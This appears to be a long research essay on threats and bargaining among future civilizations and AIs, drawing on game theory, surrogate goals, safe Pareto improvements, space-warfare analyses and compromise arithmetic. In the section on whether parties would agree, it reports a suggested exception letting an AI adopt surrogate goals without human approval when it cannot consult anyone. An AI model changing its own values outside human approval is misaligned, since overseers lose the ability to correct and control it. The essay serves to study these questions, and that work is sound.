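Samin describes a solution from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. If Alice demands 60 of 100 units and Bob considers 50 fair, Bob accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Alice then gets slightly less than 50 on average (60 × 5/6), so she can't gain by demanding more than Bob considers fair. Bob averages about 33 units, whereas he would get nothing if he always refused.

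The same rule covers any demand above 50. Bob accepts a demand for d units with a probability just under 50/d:

| Alice's demand | Chance that Bob accepts | Bob's average | Average joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 | 29 |
| 80 | 63% | 13 | 38 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 44 |

If Alice only wants more resources, she will ask for 50. If she believes she deserves 60, she may keep asking for it, and about one negotiation in six will then end without a deal. In the earlier example where Alice's theory of fairness gives her two-thirds of space and Bob's gives her half, Bob would accept her demand for two-thirds just under three times in four.

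A failed deal reduces only G if each side peacefully goes back to using its own share, but it adds to L if it starts a war or leads to a threat being carried out.

Samin extends the rule to threats. In his version of Chicken, a driver gets 5 if only the other driver swerves, and each gets −100 if they crash. The fair outcome gives each driver 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve 97% of the time. The 3% chance of a crash makes committing worse for the first driver than the fair outcome.

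The rule gives Bob much less room to compromise with Alice, because carrying out her threat lowers her payoff by only 1. He can give in at most 9% of the time without making the threat worthwhile. If she threatens him anyway, there is a 91% chance that she carries it out, compared with a 3% chance of a crash in Chicken. The rule therefore helps least against binding threats that threateners lose little by carrying out, and advanced technology might make such threats possible. Samin recommends refusing outright when a target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

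The rule can also fail if the parties keep bargaining after a refusal. Alice could demand 90, then ask for 50 if Bob refuses. She would average about 72 units. To prevent this, Bob has to treat his refusal as final, but then he might miss a better offer that Alice makes because she has learned something new. One suggestion in the discussion of Samin's post is to haggle first and use the rule only on the other side's last offer.

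Yudkowsky's original 2013 proposal involved no chance of breakdown. Two agents could earn 12 points each by cooperating throughout a game, or 8 each by never cooperating. If the first thinks 12 each is fair, and the second insists on 13 for itself and 11 for the first, they could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each would then get less than under the split the other considers fair, so neither would profit from a skewed idea of fairness. Together they would give up 3 of the 8 points that cooperation could add. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

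A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful version, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. In the 100-unit example, Alice would get 50 and Bob 40, and they would waste only 10 units. But Alice's claim would then affect only Bob's share, so she could claim 90 without losing anything and offer to lower the figure in exchange for something from Bob. Some waste seems necessary to discourage such claims.

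### Making threats less harmful

Other proposals would make conflict less destructive when demands do clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements for people who send representatives to bargain for them. Before the bargaining, the people jointly tell their representatives to ignore some strategies and to value outcomes differently. They choose these instructions so that none of them can end up worse off than under ordinary instructions. They don't need to agree on a fair deal or guess how the representatives will behave.

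A surrogate goal, such as the aversion to platinum spheres described earlier, is one example. Suppose Bob would give in to Alice's threat half the time, and that after adopting the new aversion he is just as likely to pay when she threatens to build spheres. If carrying out that threat costs her 0.9 instead of 1, she expects to gain 4.55 from it, compared with 4.5 from threatening animals, so she switches to spheres. By Bob's original values, his expected loss falls from 30 to 5, which is the amount he pays on average. Alice still carries out half her threats, so p hasn't changed, but an executed threat now does him almost no harm.

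This works only if Bob is as likely to give in as before. Once he knows the spheres are harmless, he will be tempted to refuse more often, and if Alice expects that, she will go back to threatening animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents may therefore have to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the policy cares about the surrogate threat. Alice might also think the new aversion is a ruse. Baumann argues in a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk that this would leave the target no worse off, because it would still care about its original goal and respond to threats against that goal.

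Simulated conflict applies the same idea to war. In Fearon's example of two states that dispute $100, each expects to gain only $30 from war. If they agree to honor the result of a simulated war, or of a lottery with the same odds, each expects $50. Neither gives up bargaining power, since its chance of winning is the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two rough historical precedents: single combat and "counting coup," in which Native American warriors won honor by touching an enemy in battle.

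The substitute can itself be a form of conflict. In another of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, both will try to seize control without using the device. A takeover attempt could still be very destructive, so this kind of agreement might reduce the loss but leave much of it.

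The loser of a simulated war also has to accept the result. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study agreements based on promises that others can check afterwards by observing behavior, such as disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Checking behavior may be easier than inspecting another civilization's software, though it would still be slow over great distances.

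### Would the parties agree to this?

Parties might refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement that would make them all better off, for fear that taking part would weaken their bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) identifies conditions under which each party would want to join. In the paper's model, the parties bargain through computer programs that can read each other's code.

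Their main example is about scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If their AI assistants demand different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. A "renegotiation program" makes the same demand the assistant would otherwise make, but if the demands clash and the other program is also set to renegotiate, it proposes the third slot, so both people get 1.

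DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party never expects to do worse by using such a program, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They also prove that, with a more flexible kind of program, each party can secure at least what it would get in its least favorable *efficient* outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The more flexible programs specify a set of acceptable fallbacks, so the parties don't have to make identical proposals. A party can safely offer a fallback that is no better for its opponent than giving in, because the opponent gains nothing by provoking a conflict to get it.

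If Alice and Bob met the conditions for the second result, Bob would be guaranteed to do no worse than his least favorable efficient outcome, which is to pay Alice and lose 10. An executed threat, in which he would lose 50, could no longer happen. But he could still lose as much as he would to successful extortion, so the guarantee would be worth very little if Alice could demand everything he has. It would also be weak if Alice enjoyed his suffering, because Bob's least favorable efficient outcome is the one she likes best, and it would then include his suffering.

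The proofs assume that the parties can read each other's code exactly, submit their programs simultaneously and know each other's payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the core argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, though its researchers still have to check this. They also think the more flexible program needs fixing, because it offers its fallback even to counterparts that have started to bargain more aggressively.

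The Center on Long-Term Risk gives three reasons why an agent might decline a safe Pareto improvement. One is that the other participants may demand more once a clash harms them less. The effect could be large in the game from the earlier section, in which two sides divide 100 units and each demands 60 or 40. If a clash does 150 units of harm to each side, careful players clash in 0.25% of bargains and jointly lose 1 unit on average. Suppose they agree to a fallback that gives each side 40 after a clash. If they don't change their demands, the average joint loss falls to 0.05. But a clash is now no worse than giving in, so each side can demand 60 every time. If both do, they waste 20 units in every bargain, 20 times the original loss. Even then, the fallback would be an improvement if more than 5% of bargains would otherwise have ended in a clash.

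Taking part protects an agent only if the other side demands what it would have demanded had the agent stayed out. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that the other side demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the agent would stay out. An AI could meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but only because it expected the counterpart to take part. It would have demanded 50% had it known the counterpart would stay out. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

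Another reason to decline is that parties outside the agreement might bargain harder against anyone who joins, perhaps because they see joining as a sign of weakness. A later post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list discusses the related possibility that an agent would stay out to signal aggressiveness. Finally, agents may decline because they insist on different improvements. For example, two rivals might both prefer a simulated war to a real one, but each might insist on a simulation that favors its own side. They would then face the same kind of bargaining problem that the simulation was supposed to solve.

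In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk judged that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely. AIs or humans could rule them out by mistake, so the center is testing whether current models make unwise commitments. A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. If developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed all humans, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. Even without such mistakes, the parties might not set up these agreements before a conflict begins.

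### Contracts and laws

Forethought hopes for unbreakable contracts, but doubts that groups could agree on a legal ban on threats and keep it stable. The ban would have to stop people from using these contracts to make threats binding, while still allowing contracts that support trade.

Groups may find it easier to agree on a ban before they know who would benefit from threats. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so waiting until everyone knows more would make them impossible. A ban on threats could be one of these deals. Suppose a group is equally likely to end up in Alice's position or Bob's, and victims give in half the time. If we put the payoffs on one scale, Alice's position is worth 4.5 and Bob's is worth −30, for an average of about −13. The group would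 sign a ban that raised this average to 0. If it knew it would be in Alice's position, it would want at least 4.5 in compensation for signing.

But an early ban could lock in a poor definition of a threat. If the definition is too narrow, extorters will design their demands to fit the gap. If it is too broad, the ban could prohibit useful trades. If groups can amend the law, they can fix such errors, but a powerful group can also weaken the ban later.

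Enforcing the ban could be harder if everyone has learned to refuse threats. Samin argues that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents, because they would treat it like any other threat. A reader disagreed, arguing that a state has good reason to punish offenders anyway, to discourage everyone else. If so, punishment could help enforce a ban on threats, but extorters could also build a reputation by punishing targets who refuse. Samin does accept imprisoning offenders to stop them from committing more crimes, and refusing to trade with them.

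A ban that works by prevention would avoid this dispute. For instance, groups could build limits into every self-replicating probe before launch so that no probe can create the things other groups most hate. The limits would last only if the probes' descendants couldn't remove them, and every group capable of launching probes would have to accept them. A civilization from elsewhere, or a faction that launched in secret, could still make threats.

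### What this implies for the execution rate

If these methods work as their supporters hope, few threats would lead to serious harm, but they wouldn't all lower p:

| Method | Number of threats (n) | Chance of execution (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing every threat | Near zero if threateners expect refusal | Near 100% for any binding threats that remain |
| Giving in some of the time | Near zero if threateners understand the rule | Reduced, but only slightly when execution is cheap |
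| Surrogate goals | About the same | About the same, with little harm from each execution |
| Simulated conflict | Unknown, since demands may rise | Near zero among parties that honor the result |
| Legal ban | Near zero wherever the ban holds | Unknown for threats that evade it |

The forecasts from DiGiovanni and the Center on Long-Term Risk suggest that p is well below the rate in human disputes, at least for the most destructive threats, but neither includes a numerical estimate. The methods also may not fail independently, because refusal, surrogate goals and simulated conflict all depend on parties being able to verify each other's policies. If each method failed 10% of the time, all three would fail in 1 in 1,000 cases if their failures were independent, but in 1 in 10 if they always failed together.

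The average could also depend heavily on who declines to take part. If a random 90% of potential clashes were covered, an execution rate of 2% would fall to 0.2%. But the parties most likely to clash may be the least willing to join. In the earlier game with 2% stubborn parties, suppose a clash does 950 units of harm to each side. Only stubborn parties clash, and the average joint loss is 0.8 units. If everyone except the stubborn parties adopts the 40-unit fallback, the loss is still 0.8. If the stubborn parties adopt it too and nobody raises their demands, the loss falls to 0.008.

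## How much could open war between expanding civilizations destroy?

A group that wants another group's galaxies might try to take them by force instead of making threats. Apart from suffering during the fighting, the worst such a war can do is reduce the value of the future to 0, whereas executed threats can push it far below 0. Published views on how much war would destroy range from almost nothing to nearly everything, and they differ mainly over whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space.

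### Why conquest might not pay

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, analyzes a hypothetical war between a civilization in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls all the energy of its galaxy and has technology at the limits of known physics.

Lasers would give no warning, because no signal could arrive before the beam. But if the attacker were 2.5 million light-years away, its information about a target's position would be 5 million years old when the beam arrived. It could still hit stars and planets, because they move so predictably. But a habitat that changed course at random every few thousand years could be almost anywhere by then.

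Projectiles fired at close to the speed of light can steer toward moving targets as they approach. But they are slower than light, so a defender who spots the launch of one traveling at 90% of light speed has more than 250,000 years to prepare. The defender only needs to blind the projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. An invasion fleet has the worst prospects because it has to carry fuel for braking, and the defender could see it slowing down for thousands of years before it arrived.

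Millidge, who notes that he isn't a physicist, concludes that an attacker would usually spend more resources than the conquered galaxy was worth. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, argues that the laser beams he describes would spread out much more than he assumes, but that his conclusion probably still holds. It also objects that he assumes evenly matched rivals, which makes the result partly circular.

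A simple calculation shows when that assumption matters. Suppose a galaxy has 100 units of resources, and an attacker must spend D units to overcome each unit of defense. An attacker who wants a profit will stay away if it would use more resources than it would gain, so the defender can deter it by spending slightly more than 100/(D + 1) units on defense. An attacker who wants to destroy the defender regardless of its own losses will stay away only if it doesn't have enough resources to win.

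| Attacker's cost per unit of defense (D) | Defense needed against an attacker who wants a profit | Defense needed against one hostile galaxy that would spend everything | Defense needed against ten such galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 33% | Impossible |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 100% |
| 30 | 3% | 3% | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 10% |

A larger rival is much more dangerous if it hates the defender, but not if it only wants a profit, because conquest still takes more resources than it yields. Millidge makes an exception for attackers driven by hatred, and thinks one could keep up a siege indefinitely using a small but significant part of its energy. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis in 2026, adds that even an ideological attacker might get what it wants with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

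The table leaves out the value lost to defense. To be hard to hit, a civilization would have to dismantle its stars for fuel and scatter its people and computers among billions of moving habitats. This would waste some energy and slow down any mind that depends on fast communication between its parts. Millidge doesn't say how much value would be lost this way. It could be more than the weapons themselves would destroy, and a cautious civilization would lose it even if nobody ever attacked.

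A strong defense might also prevent losses that don't come from war. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi is concerned with futures that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen, such as one in which beings that care only about reproducing crowd out everyone else. Assadi thinks a world government or strong cooperation between many groups could prevent this. A strong defensive advantage could too, because a well-defended group can ignore its competitors. For example, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept a way of life that farmers had displaced almost everywhere else, before Europeans could reach them easily.

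In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, but Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favor defense. Civilizations would also have to give up consumption now for security far in the future. Assadi gives no probabilities, but says the chance of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three safeguards are missing. If each had a 50% chance of being missing, given that the ones before it were, this lower bound would be 12.5%.

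### Would fear of retaliation prevent attacks?

Civilizations that occupy only one star system are in a much weaker position. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries about half as much energy as the world's nuclear arsenal, according to figures in Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013). A civilization might therefore want to destroy a neighbor before the neighbor could destroy it.

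Korhonen argues that this would be a bad gamble. To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid a response from anyone else. If it is 95% sure of each step, its chance of being attacked in return is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

If the attacker is 90% sure of each step, the chance that at least one fails is 34%. The third step may be the hardest. Even with a million civilizations spread evenly across our galaxy, the attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived, and the victim might have moved some of its people elsewhere. If the attacker were only 50% sure of the third step and 95% sure of the others, the chance of failure would rise to 57%. Korhonen applies the same reasoning to colonies of a single species, whose relatives would be the most likely witnesses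 to an attack.

Korhonen infers from debates about nuclear weapons that the prospect of losing between 1% and 10% of everything it has can deter an attacker. An 18.5% chance of losing its only planet is well above that range. But if the attacker owns 10,000 star systems and has the same chance of losing ten of them to retaliation, its expected loss is about 0.02%. This kind of deterrence therefore weakens as civilizations spread, while defense by distance becomes stronger.

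Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked. Branwen (2009) argues in *Colder wars* that victims in space may be unable to identify the attacker or strike back at all, because attackers could send asteroids from any direction without being noticed. If victims and witnesses could identify the attacker only half the time, the 18.5% would fall to about 9%. Korhonen leaves out accidents and attacks motivated by ideology, so the model can't be used to estimate how often wars would occur.

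### Wars before the borders settle

Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small advantage in a war between neighboring stars, where information is years or centuries old rather than millions of years old. He expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement, when several factions arrive at about the same time, and few after that. Wiblin concludes that most of the universe's resources would escape destruction, and that a land grab lasting a few million years would largely determine who owns them.

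An early war could still destroy much of the future's expected value, depending on the moral view. Suppose two equally strong groups fight over all of space instead of splitting it evenly. The war destroys 2% of it, and the winner uses the rest for things the loser considers worthless. On a linear view, half of space is worth 0.50 to each group and an even chance of winning the remaining 98% is worth 0.49, so each group's expected loss is only 0.01. On a bounded view where one galaxy provides almost all the possible value, half of space is worth almost 1 and an even chance of winning is worth about 0.5. The same physical damage then comes with an expected loss of about 0.5, which is 50 times larger.

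### Weapons that could destroy a whole galaxy

Space favors defenders only if everyone's weapons have a limited reach. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists dangers that might start in one place and destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy. Self-replicating probes could find and attack every inhabited system. Strange matter, which is hypothetical, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. In vacuum decay, also hypothetical, empty space would fall into a lower-energy state within a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

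JordanStone gives two rough guesses for each danger, which can be multiplied:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization if it occurred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |

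If these guesses were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the five is a real danger of this kind. But the first three depend on JordanStone's belief that attackers would have the advantage because a probe could study any defense and redesign itself to defeat it. JordanStone calls this a minority view among the people they have discussed it with. If it is wrong and defenders can stop all three, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one of vacuum decay and strange matter is a real danger.

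Most of that 58% comes from vacuum decay. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden points out that JordanStone's 50% comes from a survey about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. The probability in the same survey that any technology could trigger it was much lower. If that probability were 10%, the combined figure would fall from 58% to 24%. Finnveden sees a less than 50% chance that attackers have the advantage in space, and expects advanced AI to find solutions before people settle many stars.

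JordanStone's figures for aliens estimate how dangerous a conflict would be, not how likely one is. Wiblin considers an attack on Earth in the next 1,000 years very unlikely, because none has happened in the past billion. A billion years without an attack would be consistent with a risk of up to about 3 in a million per 1,000 years. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if an attack had succeeded. It is also of little use for predicting what would happen once humans began to settle other galaxies.

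### How small risks add up

Settling more planets protects a civilization from local disasters, but it also creates more places where someone could start a galactic one. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple model in a comment on JordanStone's post. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the others. With N planets, the risk of losing everything in a given century is approximately

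0.1ᴺ + N/1,000,000

as long as N is small compared with a million. The risk is 10% with one planet and 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about 7 in a million, and then rises again. With a million planets it is 63% per century. Even at its lowest, the risk adds up to about 7% over a million years.

Ord's numbers are arbitrary, but they show how safe each settlement would have to be. To keep the total risk at 1% per century with 100 billion settled star systems, each system's risk would have to be 1 in 10 trillion. Ord suggests that most settlements could be unable to cause a galactic disaster, for example because they contain only machines or because their inhabitants live in virtual worlds. Another commenter suggests sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. If planets shared a safeguard, their risks would no longer be independent, as Ord assumes they are. Adding planets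 might then barely increase the total risk, but one flaw in the safeguard could affect all of them.

JordanStone argues that a galactic disaster is effectively certain, given enough time. That is true if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 90%.

A disaster that is likely to happen eventually doesn't destroy all the value of the future, because some of that value is produced before it strikes. Suppose a civilization would produce value at a steady rate for 10 billion years, but faces a 1 in 100 million risk of being destroyed each century. It has a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time, but loses only about 37% of its expected value. If the risk were 1 in a million per century, it would lose 99%.

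### Resources burned in a race

Even groups that never fight could waste much of the resources in space by racing to claim them. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith describes a race in which each group uses up resources to settle galaxies before its rivals, although all of them would prefer to go slower.

A probe traveling at 99.9% of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one traveling at 99%, though it is less than 1% faster. But over a billion light-years, the faster probe arrives about 9 million years earlier, which leaves plenty of time to build defenses.

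Suppose two groups are racing for 100 galaxies. A group that travels slowly keeps 90% of the resources in each galaxy it settles, while one that travels fast keeps 60%. If one group is fast and the other slow, the fast group gets 80 galaxies.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A group that goes slowly keeps | 45 | 18 |
| A group that goes fast keeps | 48 | 30 |

Each group does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 galaxies' worth of resources instead of 45. This loss depends on how much fuel faster settlement needs. If small probes are enough, the loss could be tiny, and JordanStone thinks humanity could fairly easily launch an operation to settle the entire reachable universe.

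Carlsmith is optimistic that groups could avoid many such races through binding agreements, since everyone would benefit. He worries more about "locusts," his name for agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and would have no reason to agree to slow down. In the example, a group facing a locust would have to race too, and would keep 30 instead of 18. The locust would burn whatever it took. If defenders don't have the advantage, the group would also need a large arsenal to keep what it had settled.

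A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives a rare estimate of the total loss. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that space favors defenders in most respects, and that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose around 20% of the value of the future in expectation. The commenter seems to assume that locusts would destroy nearly everything if attackers had the advantage and nearly nothing otherwise. If they destroyed half in the first case, the loss would be 10%. It would also be lower if nobody created locusts or if other groups stopped them early, as Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require. But the commenter considers vacuum decay and hasty launches separate dangers of comparable size, so the losses in this section could total more than 20%.

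### Why secure borders don't stop threats

A strong defense would protect Alice as well as Bob. She could run her cruel farms inside her own galaxy, and he could not get there to stop her. Aviel Parrack makes a similar point in a comment on JordanStone's post, arguing that if defense dominates, a civilization could not end torture elsewhere by going to war.

Suppose every group puts 3% of its resources into defense, which completely prevents war, and Bob's badness ratio, k, is 100. If Alice then carries out a threat that uses 0.1% of all resources, Bob loses another 10% of achievable value, more than three times what he loses to defense.

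Secure borders remove some threats, since Alice can no longer frighten Bob by threatening to invade. But they also make it safer for her to carry out the threats that remain, and they make a legal ban on threats hard to enforce unless the groups built limits into their probes before launch.

Weapons of galactic reach, such as one that triggers vacuum decay, would give Bob another option. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for using such a weapon is to end suffering on an astronomical scale. In an earlier example, threats used 0.2% of all resources, and the future had a value of −1.0 for someone with a k of 1,000. That person would consider vacuum decay an improvement, because it would raise the value to 0. For someone with a k of 1, the same future was worth 0.996, and vacuum decay would destroy all of that value.

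## Are the expected losses larger than the gains from compromise?

To judge compromise, we need to compare it with a future in which the same groups, with the same values, never bargained. A person who would welcome vacuum decay is making a different comparison, between a future full of threats and no future at all. Bargaining multiplies the value of the future on some moral views and adds almost nothing on others, so the losses from the same executed threats could be smaller than the gains from compromise on some views and much larger on others.

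### How much does bargaining add?

Ord gives a small present-day example in *Moral Trade* (2015). Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul cares mainly about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. She roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost, and the fight against poverty gets several hundred dollars a year.

In Tomasik's race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, evenly matched sides each gain about 10 points from a deal, but a weaker side can gain more. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the Nash bargaining solution gives them about 88 points and the welfarists about 34. The ecologists could expect 80 points from fighting, so they gain 8. The welfarists could expect 20, so they gain 14, a 70% increase. The weaker side does well because the stronger side gives up little to meet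 its first requests. Giving the welfarists 20 points lowers the ecologists' total by only 4.

Some values give agents nothing to gain from compromise. Suppose one AI wants only paperclips and has twice the power of another that wants only staples. If fighting destroys nothing, a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third is worth exactly as much to each as fighting for everything at the same odds. They could both gain if staples could be designed with room for paperclips inside. An agent whose value rises with the square of its resources would prefer to fight, because a 50% chance of everything is worth 1/2 to it and a guaranteed half is worth only 1/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

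Forethought expects little gain from trade between linear views for the same reason. Similar values may even make trade harder. For example, two groups that both value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer environmentalists, because no single act can honor both gods.

Bounded views are much easier to satisfy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a policy that gives 0.01% of resources to humans and 99.99% to digital minds capable of far greater well-being. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it could be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the economy would be much larger than today's.

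But if 0.01% of space is enough for a bounded view, its holders may not need to bargain for more. Suppose they have a tenth of all power. If everyone races to control all of space, they have a 10% chance of getting what they want, so the race is worth 0.10 to them. If every group peacefully uses its own share instead, their tenth of space is worth at least 0.90 to them. Avoiding the race therefore gains them at least 0.80, while bargaining can add at most another 0.10.

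People with linear views can gain a lot from compromise with groups that need little. In the galaxy deal, the utilitarians might start with 1% of the power and end up with nearly all of space. They would gain much less if many other groups also had linear views. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. So if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists might get about 1% of space once the easily satisfied groups had taken what they needed. That is ten times their original 0.1% share, but it adds only 0.9 percentage points of achievable value.

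### Will altruists have anything to bargain with?

Christiano is fairly optimistic in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that natural selection favors patience, because patient investors accumulate more wealth and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. Preferences about the long run should therefore come to dominate, and Christiano thinks most people's long-run preferences are fairly altruistic. By his own values, he expects a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests to be perhaps 10 times worse than a future shaped by those values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He also thinks altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

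Suppose altruists have 1% of resources and would get 1% of achievable value without bargaining. If bargaining would raise this to 10%, compromise would add 9 percentage points. This gives a middle case between the galaxy deal and a bargain among linear views, though Christiano doesn't make the calculation himself.

Crawford (2024) objects in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that fanatics can care about the distant future too. He models how the shares of different groups change when some spread their values faster than others. In one example, 1% of the population are initially altruistic longtermists, 0.2% are fanatics, and the rest care only about the short term. The altruists spread their values at a rate of 1.5 and the fanatics at 1.8, compared with 1 for everyone else. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

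Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, and that altruists may gain influence because they are more willing to compromise. But careful altruists hesitate to take drastic action when they are unsure of the consequences, while fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to these outcomes. If he is right, the gains from compromise are about as uncertain as the losses from threats, and fanatics could both reduce the gains and make more of the threats.

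In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him closer to 10%, and he lowered the figure to 5–10% after further analysis. The increase doesn't measure the gains from compromise alone, because the essay also considers whether people might come to agree about morality. It may also leave out much of the damage from threats, because MacAskill sets s-risks aside when he says that partial agreement and trade are enough to raise the figure comfortably above 1%.

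### How many threats would cancel the gain?

Let s be the value a moral view gets without compromise and g the value it gets with compromise, before we subtract anything for threats. If executed threats take up a share f of resources, they reduce the good to (1 − f)g and add bads worth f·k. Compromise breaks even when

(1 − f)g − f·k = s

which gives a break-even threat share of

f = (g − s)/(g + k)

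This assumes that no threats occur without compromise. For a view that starts at 1% of achievable value, the results are:

| Value with compromise (g) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (neighbors need little) | 47% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 10% (the case based on Christiano) | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 1.5% (neighbors are mostly linear) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

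The highest figure in the table is nearly 100,000 times the lowest. If compromise accounted for all of MacAskill's revision from 1% to about 7.5%, threats would have to take up 6% of resources to cancel the gain when k is 1. If bads weigh 4 to 10 times as much as goods, as MacAskill suggests, the break-even share would be between about 0.6% and 1.6%.

On bounded views with no floor, one star system of bads can cancel a near-perfect future. k is then about 10²², so even a gain from 1% to 90% is outweighed by one star system of executed threats. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) concludes more generally that, on such views, humanity's survival is bad in expectation if there is more than about a 1 in 10²² chance that someone devotes all accessible resources to the worst possible ends.

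However, a high badness ratio may matter less than it appears to in the table. Suppose each extorter demands 1% of achievable value and threatens only slightly more harm than that. The victim then loses about one percentage point from each threat carried out, whatever k is. Extorters would have to carry out about nine threats on average to cancel a gain of 9 points. They would have to make about 450 threats if they carried out 2% of them, but only about 13 if they carried out 70%. For a view that gains half a point from compromise, 25 threats would be enough to cancel the gain even at the 2% rate.

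So k affects the result mainly when threats are larger than the demands behind them. This can happen, for example, when extorters enjoy the harm, misjudge how bad it is for the victim, or leave carrying it out to machines that never stop.

### Would the threats have happened anyway?

Alice can threaten Bob even if they have never traded. She only needs to be able to reach him and commit to carrying out the threat. Threats that groups would make anyway shouldn't count against compromise.

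Suppose k is 100, s is 1% and g is 10%, and threats would take up 0.05% of resources even without compromise. The future without compromise is then worth about −0.04 instead of 0.01. The break-even threat share with compromise rises from about 0.09% to 0.14%, because only the threats that compromise adds count against it.

Compromise could also reduce the number of threats. If the groups' bargain included a ban that cut the threat share from 0.05% to 0.02%, they would gain about 0.12, with about three-quarters coming from trade and the rest from fewer executed threats. For someone with a k of 1,000, the fall in threats would be worth 0.30, more than three times as much as the trade.

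The effect could go the other way if threats depended on technology or institutions that groups created for trade. For example, if a court enforced every contract, Alice could make a threat against Bob credible by signing a contract with a third party in which she promises to carry it out. Groups that never built such a court might have fewer ways to commit to threats. Similarly, two civilizations that know nothing about each other's values can't trade, but they also can't work out which threats would be most effective.

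On the view that one star system of bads outweighs everything good, the gains from compromise hardly affect the decision. People who hold this view should favor whichever arrangement leads to the fewest bads, which could be a compromise that prevents threats. The possibility of a terrible outcome is not enough reason for them to oppose bargaining, because without bargaining, a cruel ruler could also use most of space for things they hate.

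### How much could extorters take without carrying out a threat?

If Bob always pays, nobody carries out a threat, but he may lose everything he gained from compromise. Let e be the fraction of his value that he hands over. With no executed threats, he breaks even when (1 − e)g = s, so

e = 1 − s/g

If compromise raises his value from 1% to 90%, extorters would have to take about 99% of it before he did worse than without bargaining. If compromise raises his value to 10%, they would have to take 90%, and if it raises his value only to 1.5%, a third.

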